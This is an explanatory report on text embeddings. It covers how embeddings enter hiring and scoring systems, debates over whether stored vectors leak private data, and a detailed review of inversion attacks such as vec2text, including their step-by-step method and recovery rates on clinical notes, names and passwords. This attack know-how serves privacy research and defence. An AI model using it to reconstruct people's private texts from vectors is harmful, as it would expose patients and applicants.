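# What text embeddings reveal about people, and how they carry demographic signals into decisions

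## How text about people becomes an embedding, and who handles it

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A machine-learning model called an encoder computes the list, and it gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Every list from a given encoder has the same length, however long the text is. Computers can compare these lists quickly, so embeddings are now common in software that works with text. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* names search, clustering, recommendation, anomaly detection and classification among their uses. Much of the text that organisations embed is about people: résumés, cover letters, clinical notes, complaints and reviews.

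An embedding provider is a company or group that offers an encoder. A provider may run the encoder on its own machines and sell access over the internet through an embedding API, as Google Cloud does with *Gemini Embedding 2*, generally available since April 2026. Or it may publish the encoder's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, as Google did with EmbeddingGemma in 2025. A deployer is an organisation that uses embeddings in its own product, database or decision system.

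### From a sentence to a vector

*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes its encoder step by step. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the other tokens, so "ward" in a sentence about a hospital ends up with different numbers from "ward" in a sentence about a council election. After the last layer, each token still has its own vector, which is 768 numbers long.

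Pooling reduces the token vectors to one. EmbeddingGemma uses mean pooling, which averages the vectors position by position. An encoder can also keep only the first or last token's vector, or learn how much weight to give each token. Schechter Vera and colleagues found that the plain average scored best overall, although it has no learned parameters. Two matrix multiplications then expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. OpenAI's two current encoders return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. They accept up to 8,192 tokens, about ten pages by the company's rule of thumb, so a whole résumé and its cover letter can fit into one vector.

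Many systems then normalise the vector, dividing it by its length so that the new length is 1. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. When both vectors have length 1, the result is just x · y.

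Suppose an encoder produced vectors of only three numbers, and gave these (made-up) ones to three sentences:

- "Amina nurses children on a hospital ward": (4, 3, 0)
- "Grace looks after sick children at a clinic": (3, 4, 0)
- "Piotr drives a delivery lorry at night": (0, 3, 4)

Each vector has length 5, so normalising gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarity between Amina's sentence and Grace's is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, though the two sentences share hardly any words. The similarity between Amina's and Piotr's is 0.36.

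In a real embedding, the first position can't be read as "nursing". Jack Morris, who researches what embeddings contain, explains in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (2024) that people can interpret how close two embeddings are, but cannot understand the individual numbers. The numbers seem random to an engineer looking at a database of embeddings.

### Why names and occupations end up in the vector

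Nobody instructs an encoder to record a person's name, trade or way of writing. These details get in because of how developers train encoders. In contrastive training, the developer supplies pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it, and processes many pairs at once in a batch. For each text, its own partner is the right answer and the other partners in the batch are wrong answers. The penalty for text i is

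L = −log [ exp(t · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(t · s(i, j)) ]

where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between text i and candidate j, and t is a scale factor. The penalty shrinks as the right partner pulls ahead of the rest.

In *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) apply this to recruitment at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They adapted EmbeddingGemma by training it on job descriptions paired with the résumés of candidates who had progressed, so the training question for each job is "which resume in this batch is the match?" They also derive that the force on each wrong answer is proportional to that answer's share of the sum in the formula.

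The three sentences above show the effect. Suppose an advert for a children's nurse on a hospital ward has the vector (1, 0, 0) and Amina's sentence is the correct match. The similarities are 0.8 for Amina, 0.6 for Grace and 0 for Piotr. With a scale factor of 10, their shares of the sum are about 88%, 12% and 0.03%, so training pushes Grace's sentence away about 400 times as hard as Piotr's. Since the lorry driver already scores so low, training mostly has to tell the two children's nurses apart. They share an occupation, so it has to use the difference between the ward and the clinic.

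The details an embedding keeps depend on the text pairs used to train the model. A job advert does not contain the applicant's name, so training a model to match adverts to résumés gives it little direct reward for keeping the name. But EmbeddingGemma's early general-purpose training used billions of pairs of titles and body texts from websites, and a name that appears in both a headline and an article is a strong clue that they belong together. So are a shared topic, place and, to some degree, style. Two other parts of training also encourage the model to keep such details. Developers add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one, and give more weight to those that resemble it most. A separate penalty spreads the vectors out by discouraging unrelated texts from pointing in similar directions. A company that adapts such an encoder to recruitment therefore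 starts with a model that already keeps these details.

### One application, several companies

Suppose that Amina sends a résumé and cover letter to a recruitment agency. The agency is the deployer, and it holds everything she wrote.

In ManpowerGroup's pipeline, a large language model first rewrites each résumé in English under fixed headings for role, skills, expertise, education and domains. There is no heading for a name, which limits what the encoder receives, but the language model still processes the original résumé.

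An encoder then turns the text into a vector. If the agency runs an encoder it has downloaded, the text stays on machines the agency controls. If it uses an embedding API, the provider receives the text and sends back the vector. OpenAI states that it does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain customer content, for up to 30 days, but customers can apply to have their content left out. Yashwant and colleagues treat the choice between a hosted service and a local encoder as a separate deployment decision because job orders and candidate profiles are confidential. They weigh the convenience of an API against its cost, its delays and restrictions on where data may go.

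The agency then puts the vector into a vector database, which stores embeddings and finds those closest to a query. The database's host may receive the original text or only the vectors. *Legacy integrated indexes (legacy Records API)* describes indexes to which customers of Pinecone, a vector database company, upload text that Pinecone embeds on its own servers. Customers can instead compute the vectors elsewhere and upload only those. According to a post on Pinecone's blog, the method for uploading text stores the full text next to the vector, and the customer cannot switch this off. The post's workaround is to request the vector first and then store it without the text. Even a database without the original documents usually holds other facts about the person, such as the postcode, availability and certifications in ManpowerGroup's index.

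Finally a scoring model takes the vector, often together with other data, and produces a number that a recruiter sees.

| Party | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Yes | No |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes |
| Provider of a hosted encoder | Yes | Yes |
| Provider of downloadable weights | No | No |
| Database host, customer uploads text | Yes | Yes |
| Database host, customer uploads vectors | Only if the customer attaches it | Yes |
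| Scoring model | No | Yes, often shortened |

Vectors can also spread further than the text they came from. According to OpenAI's guide, customers may share their embeddings online because they own their inputs and outputs, and they are responsible for the legality of what they submit. A contractor who receives an exported file, or a thief who copies the database, may have only the vectors.

### Search over stored vectors

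To search, the deployer embeds a query with the same encoder and retrieves the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. For the nursing advert, this ranks Amina first, Grace second and Piotr third. ManpowerGroup combines this ranking with an ordinary keyword ranking, because embeddings can underweight short codes such as the name of a driving licence class. Each candidate gets a score of 1/(k + rank) from each list, where k is a constant, commonly 60, and the sum of the two scores determines the final order. Filters remove people who live too far away or are unavailable. If a recruiter reads only the top of the list, the embedding helps determine who gets considered at all.

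A stored vector can represent a person as well as a document. OpenAI's guide shows how to average the embeddings of all the reviews a customer has written and use the result to predict which products that customer will like.

### Embeddings as columns in a table

Many decisions about people use a tabular decision system, a model that scores people from a table with one row per person and one column per feature. These models take numbers as input, so any free-text field has to be converted. OpenAI recommends embeddings as a general way to convert both job titles and longer text.

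Companies already use embeddings in hiring. In *AI-powered talent matching*, Eightfold AI describes how its own product embeds every résumé and job description, shortens the vectors and combines them with features such as overlap in skills and similarity between past employers. A model fitted to tens of millions of past candidate–job pairs with known outcomes turns these into a score from 0 to 5, so past hiring decisions directly shape the scores. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) reports a deployed system that attaches eight small scoring components to an encoder, one for each aspect of fit. Its 168,772 training labels came from a language model whose instructions the team had refined with recruiters' feedback, so the system reproduces that model's judgement.

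To turn table rows into model input, Koloski, Margeloiu and colleagues (*LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, 2025) wrote each cell as a sentence of the form "This {col} is {value}", embedded it with an unchanged encoder and passed the result to a small neural network. On a German credit dataset, a simple network's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.2%. The method helped on average across the seven datasets, but decision-tree methods generally still did better.

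*STRABLE* (Blayer, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 108 real tables containing text, uses a more standard method. It embeds each text cell separately, reduces the embedding to 30 numbers and adds those numbers to the table as columns. The reduction usually relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most and keeps each vector's position along them. Adding the text columns improved predictions for every type of model tested. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for free text, with 30 components per column. Its model needs no training on the deployer's data; it takes rows with known outcomes as context and uses them to predict the outcomes of new rows.

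OpenAI's guide warns that shrinking embeddings with PCA by even 10% generally makes predictions worse, but Blayer and colleagues got worse results when they kept 60 or 120 components instead of 30. The difference is probably due to the texts. The median cell in their benchmark had 17 characters, and only about 8% of text columns were free text. A cover letter contains more information that could be lost when its embedding is shrunk.

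Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TILE*, changed what the encoder receives. Take a row with nine years of experience, a postcode and a cover letter. TILE proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the row out as text, in the pattern "The <column name> is <cell value>", and feeds the whole row to a language model.
2. It takes the token vectors from a middle layer and averages those belonging to each text column, so the letter gets one vector of its own.
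3. It rescales that vector and cuts it with PCA, by default to 30 numbers, or more if the table is narrow.
4. It places these numbers beside the original numeric columns, here the nine years of experience, and hands the combined row to a table model, which returns the prediction.

Across 100 datasets, TILE beat the strongest competing method on 90% of the data splits. Much of the advantage came from letting each column's vector depend on the other columns; when Lefebvre and colleagues blocked this, accuracy fell clearly. Because the language model processes the letter in the context of its row, identical letters in two different rows get different vectors. If the applicant's age or sex came before the letter in the row, the letter's vector can contain information about it. A deployer who later deletes the age column may therefore not remove all the information about age.

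### Three kinds of disclosure

*Text recovery*, or embedding inversion, means reconstructing all or much of a text from its embedding. Researchers have shown this is possible, so someone who copied only the agency's vectors might be able to read parts of Amina's letter.

*Attribute inference* means predicting a fact about a person, such as gender or nationality, from an embedding without reconstructing the text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on embeddings of texts for which the fact is known. The text doesn't have to mention the fact, as long as its wording or content correlates with it.

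*Influence on a decision* occurs when demographic signals in the embedding change a person's score, and scores can shift by group. This can happen without an attacker and without anyone learning anything about Amina. The agency may not know it is happening, and she would see only that another applicant got the interview.

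## Four views of what embeddings give away

People who build, sell and study embeddings disagree about how much harm the vectors can do. Some think a stored vector is safer than the text it came from, while others want companies to guard it as closely as the text. Some researchers would test each vector before judging its safety. Others worry less about leaks than about scoring models that pick up on gender or ethnicity.

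### Vectors are safer than text

Huang, Tsai and colleagues write in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) that vector database services encourage customers to upload private data and claim that storing embeddings is safe because customers send vectors, not text. They name Chroma and Faiss as examples but quote neither, and Faiss is a software library that companies can run themselves. Patrick Walsh reports in *"Embeddings Aren't Human Readable" And Other Nonsense* that senior leaders at vector database companies told him embeddings were like hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text and that nobody can turn back into the text. Walsh's company sells encryption for vectors, so he has an interest in disputing the comparison.

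Cursor, an AI code editor, has made a more careful version of the argument. It stores embeddings of its customers' code but not the code itself. In its 2025 security documentation, it wrote that current attacks rely on access to the encoder and on short texts embedded in large vectors, so reversing its own embeddings would be "somewhat difficult". It added that someone who broke into its database could definitely learn things about the code.

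The technical case rests on lost information as well as on the fact that people cannot read the numbers. Morris explains in The Gradient that an encoder's layers destroy some information as they process a text. For example, one common operation replaces every negative number with zero, and no later step can restore the lost values. The vector also has a fixed size, so it cannot hold all the information in a long enough text.

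The view is easiest to defend as a comparison between a text and its vector. A thief who steals Amina's letter can read it at once, while one who steals the vector has to identify the encoder, obtain or build an attack, and then decide whether to believe the result. On this view, an organisation that has to share one of them should share the vector.

### Vectors need the same protection as text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* after building vec2text. This method guesses a text, embeds the guess and revises it to bring its embedding closer to the target. They argue that organisations should protect embeddings like raw text, "technically and perhaps legally". The developers of ZSinvert, a later method that needs no training for each encoder, go further and say that sharing the embeddings of confidential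 documents amounts to sharing the documents.

They respond to the argument about lost information by saying that an encoder can discard a great deal and still give every text its own vector. The attacker then only has to find the text whose vector matches. Recovery would be hopeless if many different texts shared one vector, but Morris writes in The Gradient that his team never observed this in its experiments. He also calculates that a vector of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, takes up about three kilobytes, far more than a sentence of 25 words needs. The fixed size therefore offers little protection for short texts, though Morris leaves open what happens with long ones.

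Some companies hold this view too. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, and Hussain (2026), in *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, rejects the comparison of embeddings to hashes. Cryptographers design hashes to erase the structure of a text, and even those designs need constant scrutiny, whereas developers train encoders to preserve as much meaning as possible. Harvey therefore stores each customer's vectors separately and applies the same encryption and retention rules to them as to the source documents. Hussain relies on published attacks and reports no test of Harvey's own vectors. Harvey also has a commercial reason to promise strict security, though the promise commits it to extra work.

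Not all technology suppliers tell customers that vectors are safe. IBM Developer, IBM's site for programmers, warns that other models can turn a vector back into the original text or something close to it. Jina AI, an embedding provider, hosts the code for a public demonstration of text recovery. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the paper behind the demonstration, covers Jina's encoder and Google's EmbeddingGemma.

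### The risk depends on the attribute and the vector

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a situation in which a hospital might let an analyst work with vectors but not with the patient notes they were made from. If the analyst can predict a patient's race from a vector, the hospital has disclosed something it meant to restrict, even though nobody stole anything or recovered a sentence from the notes.

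They audited vectors from inside a language model that summarises hospital notes, not embeddings from a dedicated encoder. After training made patients' recorded race hard to predict from one of the model's vectors, it was still much easier to predict from another. They conclude that "the vector exposed in deployment is the vector that must be audited."

Liu and colleagues apply this argument mainly to broad claims of safety, but it also counts against broad claims of danger. A provider cannot show that an encoder is safe by testing one kind of vector for one attribute. A researcher who recovers text from one encoder's vectors also hasn't shown that every vector in every product reveals as much. Amina's agency might store a full-length embedding of her letter and pass a shortened version to its scoring model, and the two could reveal different things about her. Testing for race would also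 provide little evidence about whether the vectors reveal age, language or insurance status, which Liu and colleagues think may need separate audits.

This makes the view precise but laborious to apply. Each audit covers particular attributes, one vector and the kinds of probe the auditor tried. A stronger probe might succeed where those failed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that protecting several attributes at once is still an open problem.

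### The main harm comes from decisions

Amina can lose out even if nothing leaks. Suppose past recruiters rated men higher than equally good women, and the agency's scoring model learned from those ratings. The ratings have label bias, a systematic error in the human judgements a model trains on. If the embeddings differ between men and women, the model can learn to repeat the error, even if the agency's table has no gender column.

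*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) sets out this argument mathematically and tests it on applications to a master's programme. When the bias in past ratings depends only on gender, the bias the model inherits is the product of two quantities. The first is how large an advantage past evaluators gave men. The second is how much swapping an application's female cues for male ones raises the probability, judged from its embedding, that the applicant is a man. If either quantity is zero, the model inherits none of this bias. The paper therefore attributes part of the problem to the embeddings, whereas most earlier work had focused on the labels or on how models learn from them.

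They also describe how bias can arise from fair ratings when an embedding misses relevant information. Suppose women more often have public service experience, which admissions officers value but the embedding captures poorly. The model may then use gender as a proxy for that experience, because the two are correlated.

Isley and colleagues do not rank this harm against theft or exposure. The argument for ranking it first is that a scoring model affects every applicant, whereas a break-in may never happen. Encryption and access controls also do not prevent this harm. Isley and colleagues propose replacing general-purpose embeddings with scores on criteria that experts have chosen, such as past coursework and work experience.

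### Where the views fit together

The views mostly concern different people. The first two are about an outsider or database host who has the vectors but not the text. Liu and colleagues add the analyst or contractor who has permission to use the vectors. Isley and colleagues focus on the deployer, who has everything. An agency could, without contradiction, guard its vectors like documents, test each kind of vector before giving it to a contractor, and check whether its scores change when someone swaps the gender cues in an application.

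Only the first two views conflict directly, and they disagree mostly about how much embeddings reveal. Cursor accepts that a thief could learn something from its database, and someone can recommend full protection without believing that every text is recoverable. The agency cannot tell in advance which vectors an attacker will reverse, so treating them all like text is the cautious choice. An audit could later justify an exception.

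People can be concerned about how embeddings affect decisions whatever their position on leaks. A ranking can be biased even when the embeddings it uses are stored in a perfectly secure database, and correcting that bias would not make the database less valuable to a thief.

### Six points of disagreement

1. **How much of the text comes back?** Cursor's argument depends on attacks working less well on longer texts, and Morris and colleagues did not test texts anywhere near as long as the largest that encoders accept. Accurate recovery of whole résumés from current encoders' vectors would seriously damage the view that vectors are safer. Repeated failure would weaken the case for guarding the vectors of long documents like text, but only if several kinds of attack had failed. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a test of commercial encoders, used only vec2text, and its authors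 caution that it does not establish how the encoders would rank under other attacks. Partial recovery can matter as well. Hussain points out that a single clause or email header can reveal who is talking to whom, and about what.

2. **How much access does an attacker need?** Vec2text has to embed its guesses with the encoder that produced the stolen vector. Morris and colleagues consider this realistic because so many companies use the same few encoders. Huang and colleagues reply that attackers may not have such access, and they study a thief who has only a small set of leaked texts with their vectors. People who think vectors are safer would have to give ground if attackers could recover text from vectors alone, without knowing the encoder. If attackers in that position could learn only the general topic, keeping the encoder private would be a real safeguard, and Morris and colleagues would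 have a reason to accept lighter protection.

3. **Do personal attributes leak separately?** Morris and colleagues themselves caution that poor reconstruction of a clinical note does not rule out inferences about the patient's treatment. If probes often succeed where reconstruction fails, then failed reconstruction is no evidence of safety, and Cursor's argument would lose much of its force. Liu and colleagues expect the answer to vary. They would have to reconsider if an audit of one vector reliably predicted the results for other vectors, attributes and institutions.

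4. **Do encoded attributes change decisions?** A successful probe shows that an embedding contains a signal for gender, but a scoring model may ignore it. Isley and colleagues added artificial bias to real admissions scores so that they could control its size, which leaves open how much bias ordinary ratings contain. Their concern would look less urgent if swapping gender cues left scores unchanged in working systems trained on ratings with known bias. If scores did change in systems trained on ordinary past decisions, people who focus on theft would have to take this harm more seriously.

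5. **Does removal work?** Morris and colleagues found that a little random noise blunted their attack with only a small loss in search quality, but they noted that an attacker who trained on noisy vectors might do better. Hussain rejects noise as fragile. Liu and colleagues had some success with one vector, but it did not carry over to others. Isley and colleagues report that removing names and pronouns leaves subtler traces of gender. They also object to removing gender information from the embeddings themselves, because this pushes each group's share of admissions towards its share of applicants, even if one group is better qualified. To persuade all of them, a method would have to withstand attackers who know about it, work on every vector that leaves the system and preserve the quality of searches and selections.

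6. **Who should bear the duties?** Evidence cannot settle this alone, but it can show who is able to act. If exposure depends mainly on the encoder, the provider can test it once and publish the results for every customer. If it depends mainly on how a deployer processes its texts and which past decisions it uses for training, the provider cannot test for it in advance. Harvey, as a deployer, has accepted responsibility for its own vectors. The reasoning of Liu and colleagues points to whoever exports a vector, and that of Isley and colleagues to whoever chooses a scoring model's labels and features. Both would have reason to shift more of the burden to providers if providers' tests accurately predicted what deployers later found in their own systems.

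## Recovering text from an embedding when the encoder can be queried

A thief who copies a vector database can often use the same encoder as the database's owner, because anyone can buy access to a commercial encoder or download an open one. Let f be the encoder, x the original text and e = f(x) the stolen embedding. The thief has e and can embed any text, but does not have x. Embedding inversion means finding a text x′ whose embedding is as close as possible to e:

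x′ = arg max_z sim(f(z), e)

Here z ranges over all possible texts, sim is cosine similarity, and arg max picks the text with the highest value. Attackers who can query the encoder can also check their guesses. Morris and colleagues treat a guess as certainly right if its similarity is exactly 1.

Practical attacks train a model to propose good candidates, because there are far too many possible texts for the attacker to embed them all and compare the results. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ different sequences of 32 tokens.

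### Why a lossy encoder does not protect short texts

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that an encoder has no exact inverse if it pools its token vectors. Different sets of token vectors can have the same average. For example, (1, 3) and (3, 1) average to (2, 2), and so do (0, 4) and (4, 0).

However, the attacker is only looking for text that a person might have written, and most strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose a vector fits a thousand strings, but only one is a sentence that someone would put in a cover letter. A language model can pick out that sentence because it has learned which sequences of words are likely. This knowledge of the language makes up for the information the encoder lost.

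A long letter should be harder to recover from its embedding than a sentence, because the number of plausible texts grows quickly with length while the vector stays the same size. A random password should be harder to recover than ordinary English of the same length, because knowing English does not help predict its next character.

Morris and colleagues compared 1,000 reconstructions with the originals and found very few that had a similar embedding but different wording. Such cases are possible, because earlier research had shown that two texts can have similar embeddings without sharing any words.

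### Early attacks: loose words, then sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover a sentence's words but not their order. Their attacker embeds a large collection of other sentences and trains a small model on them to predict a sentence's words from its embedding. The better of two versions predicts one word at a time, taking into account the words already predicted.

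They tested this on 100,000 sentences from books, using four encoders. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted words that were correct with the share of original words that the attack found, ranged from 55% to 74%. When the attacker trained on Wikipedia sentences instead of sentences from other books, the score fell by only two to four and a half points, although this attacker had four times as many training sentences.

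Song and Raghunathan also studied an attacker who has the encoder's weights. This attacker can calculate how a small change in the input would move the embedding, and adjust a guess step by step. On BERT, a widely used language model with many layers, this approach scored below 1%. The score rose to 50% when the attacker first used the embedding to estimate the average of the word vectors at the bottom of the network. Still, the attacker who could only query the encoder did better on three of the four encoders, so keeping the weights secret would have given little protection.

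Li and colleagues note that a set of words does not distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". They also reran the two query-only attacks on chat messages and on questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and found that most of the recovered words were common ones such as "the" and "to". The attacks recovered less than 3% of named entities, such as people and places.

Their own attack, called GEIA, produces whole sentences. It uses GPT-2, a language model that writes one token at a time. GEIA puts the embedding where the vector of the first token would normally go, and trains GPT-2 to continue with the original sentence. GEIA recovered about 40% of the named entities in the chat messages, which averaged 12 words, and about 15% of those in the Wikipedia material. In one example, a question about the population of Fresno, seven out of ten reconstructions missed the name of the city,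 but most of them were still questions about a city's population in 2010.

GEIA generates a sentence once and doesn't check it against the stolen embedding. When Morris and colleagues tried this approach on 32-token Wikipedia passages, it reconstructed none of them exactly.

### How vec2text works

Vec2text adds the missing comparison. It proceeds as follows:

1. **First guess.** A language model takes the stolen embedding and writes a complete text. It has learned to do this from millions of texts paired with their embeddings.
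2. **Re-embedding.** The attacker runs the guess through the encoder.
3. **Comparison.** The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one. The difference gives both the size and the direction of the error.
4. **Correction.** A second model, the corrector, takes the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a new text.
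5. **Repetition.** The new text goes back to step 2. The attacker stops when the similarity reaches 1, when it no longer improves or after a set number of rounds.

Both models are versions of the language model T5 with about 235 million parameters each, which is small by current standards. T5 takes a sequence of vectors as input, so a small network converts each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors that go alongside the vectors for the words. For a guess of 32 tokens, the corrector receives 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors.

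Take the sentence "Amina nurses children on a hospital ward", whose made-up embedding after normalising was (0.8, 0.6, 0). The thief has only these three numbers. An attack with two corrections might go like this, again with made-up vectors:

| Step | Text | Its embedding | Target minus embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | Anna looks after children at a clinic | (0.60, 0.79, 0.14) | (0.20, −0.19, −0.14) | 0.95 |
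| First correction | Anna nurses children on a hospital ward | (0.79, 0.59, 0.14) | (0.01, 0.01, −0.14) | 0.99 |
| Second correction | Amina nurses children on a hospital ward | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |

The first guess has the right topic but the wrong workplace and name. The corrector was trained on many wrong guesses paired with the right answers, so it has learned which changes of wording go with which differences between embeddings. It first changes Anna's workplace from the clinic to the ward. Nearly all of the remaining difference is in the third number, so the corrector then changes the name. A real corrector must use patterns across hundreds of numbers.

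Morris and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence about a German painter. The first attempt to recover it had his name right but the wrong birthplace, day and year, with a similarity of 0.85. The second reached 0.99 and had the right year, but the day and town were still wrong. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. An attacker who stopped at 0.99 could have been left with false facts about the painter.

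Two further experiments show how much the attack depends on access to the encoder. When Morris and colleagues replaced the first guess with random tokens, the attack still recovered 50% of the texts exactly after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from a proper guess. They also trained a corrector that never received the embedding of its latest guess. It recovered 4.2% of the texts after 50 rounds, compared with 52% for the normal version.

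An attacker with more computing time can follow several guesses at once, a technique called beam search. With a beam of eight, the corrector generates eight new versions of each of eight guesses, and the attacker keeps the eight versions whose embeddings are closest to the target.

### What vec2text recovered in 2023

In the best-known result, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, roughly a long sentence. The encoder was GTR-base, an open model with 768-number embeddings. The attack was trained on five million passages of the same kind and used 50 rounds of correction with beam search. Without beam search, it recovered 40.6%.

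Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of web page passages produced by text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder. The attack recovered 60.9% of passages exactly when they were 32 tokens long, but only 8% when they averaged 81 tokens. It still recovered most of the words in the longer passages, with an F1 score of 84%. For most of these passages, an attacker would have had a largely correct text without knowing where the mistakes were.

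Preparing the attack took little money or computing time. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 in 2023, and training their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors.

They then tried the attack on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a medical research database. The database contains no real patient names, so they used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. The encoder was again GTR-base, and the attack had been trained on Wikipedia, so an attacker would not have needed medical records to prepare it. The attack recovered 89% of full names, up from 11% before any corrections, and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly.

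The attack did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on specific ones such as "hypoxic". In one note it changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson" but recovered the first name and the fact that an infant was on a breathing tube. These results suggest a serious privacy risk for short notes, since a name from a hospital database can reveal that someone was a patient even if the rest is garbled. They are weaker evidence about names in full-length notes, where a name may be a few tokens among hundreds.

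### What other researchers could repeat

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack models that Morris's team had released. Where they could use the same model on the same kind of text, their results closely matched the original ones. They exactly recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages (92% in the original) and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages (8.0% in the original).

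On 32-token web passages embedded with OpenAI's encoder, Seputis and colleagues recovered 4.8% exactly, compared with 60.9% in the original study by Morris and colleagues. This was not a direct replication, because Morris and colleagues had trained a separate attack for texts of that length and had not released it. Seputis and colleagues had to use the attack built for passages of up to 128 tokens. They conclude that vec2text works poorly on texts whose length differs from that of its training texts.

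The same 128-token attack reconstructed short Quora questions almost perfectly, so length can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the Quora questions, which were complete, the web passages were cut off at the 32-token limit. The attack may have done worse on these fragments because they differed from the longer passages it was trained on.

The two teams also tested the attack on kinds of text it had not been trained on. The table compares their BLEU scores on these texts and on web passages, the kind of text it was trained on. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original.

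| Texts | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets (Signal-1M) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia passages (Natural Questions) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| News articles (Robust04) | 127 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
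| Scientific abstracts (SciFact) | 127 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| News articles (TREC-News) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Scores fall steeply with length in both columns, so that effect is not in doubt, but the repeat scored clearly lower on five of the nine sets. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used several versions of the attack, some trained for longer. They also found that some of the original scores came from as few as 90 texts, while their own scores came from 200 for each set. The exact figures for unfamiliar text are therefore uncertain.

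Seputis and colleagues also tested passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three strength levels. The attack on OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base, which had done well on Wikipedia, recovered none. Each password was the entire text, so the results don't show how often an attacker could recover a password from the middle of an email.

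A stricter check is to retrain the attack from scratch. Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024) did this as part of a study of other languages, *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*. The first version of their paper, *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024), reports 82% exact match for GTR-base on 32-token Wikipedia passages, which is ten points below the original result but still very high. The same method recovered only 35% from multilingual-e5-base. Chen and colleagues suggest that GTR-base may be easier to attack because both it and the attack model are built on T5.

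### Languages other than English

Chen, Lent and Bjerva then attacked the multilingual encoder with texts about news and daily life in four languages, again at 32 tokens. Using a separate attack for each language, they recovered 65% of the Spanish texts exactly, 54% of the French, 47% of the German and 12% of the English. They had expected English to do better because it had the most training data, and they found no evidence that signs of translation in the English texts explained the low score. The ranking may reflect these particular texts more than the languages, but the results show that high recovery rates are not limited to English.

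An attacker does not need to know the language in advance either. A single attack trained on all four languages, with about a quarter of the data for each, recovered 57% of the Spanish texts, 50% of the French, 30% of the German and 7% of the English.

An attack trained on a different language from the original text often recovers the right content but writes it in the training language. Given the embedding of an English news sentence about Donald Trump questioning an FBI director, an attack trained on German wrote a German sentence with the same people and nearly the same meaning. This output would fail a word-by-word comparison with the original, but an attacker could translate it. *ALGEN* (2025), which describes an attack that needs far fewer training samples, reports the same tendency, usually with English as the unintended language. *LAGO* (2025) builds on that attack by using the similarities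 between languages.

The widest comparison, *Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), covers 20 languages in 12 scripts. It found that texts in Cyrillic and Arabic script were especially vulnerable, as were Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Urdu. Chinese, Japanese and Hebrew were less vulnerable. Even after 50 rounds with beam search, though, the attack on Arabic recovered only about half the words, with a BLEU score of 23, in texts that averaged just 13 words.

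Data from related languages can help an attacker. When Chen and colleagues trained an attack on both Urdu and Arabic, which share a script, the BLEU score for Urdu doubled. For Punjabi, the attack produced meaningful sentences only after also training on related languages. A deployer therefore can't assume that a language is safe just because it has little training text.

### A test of commercial encoders

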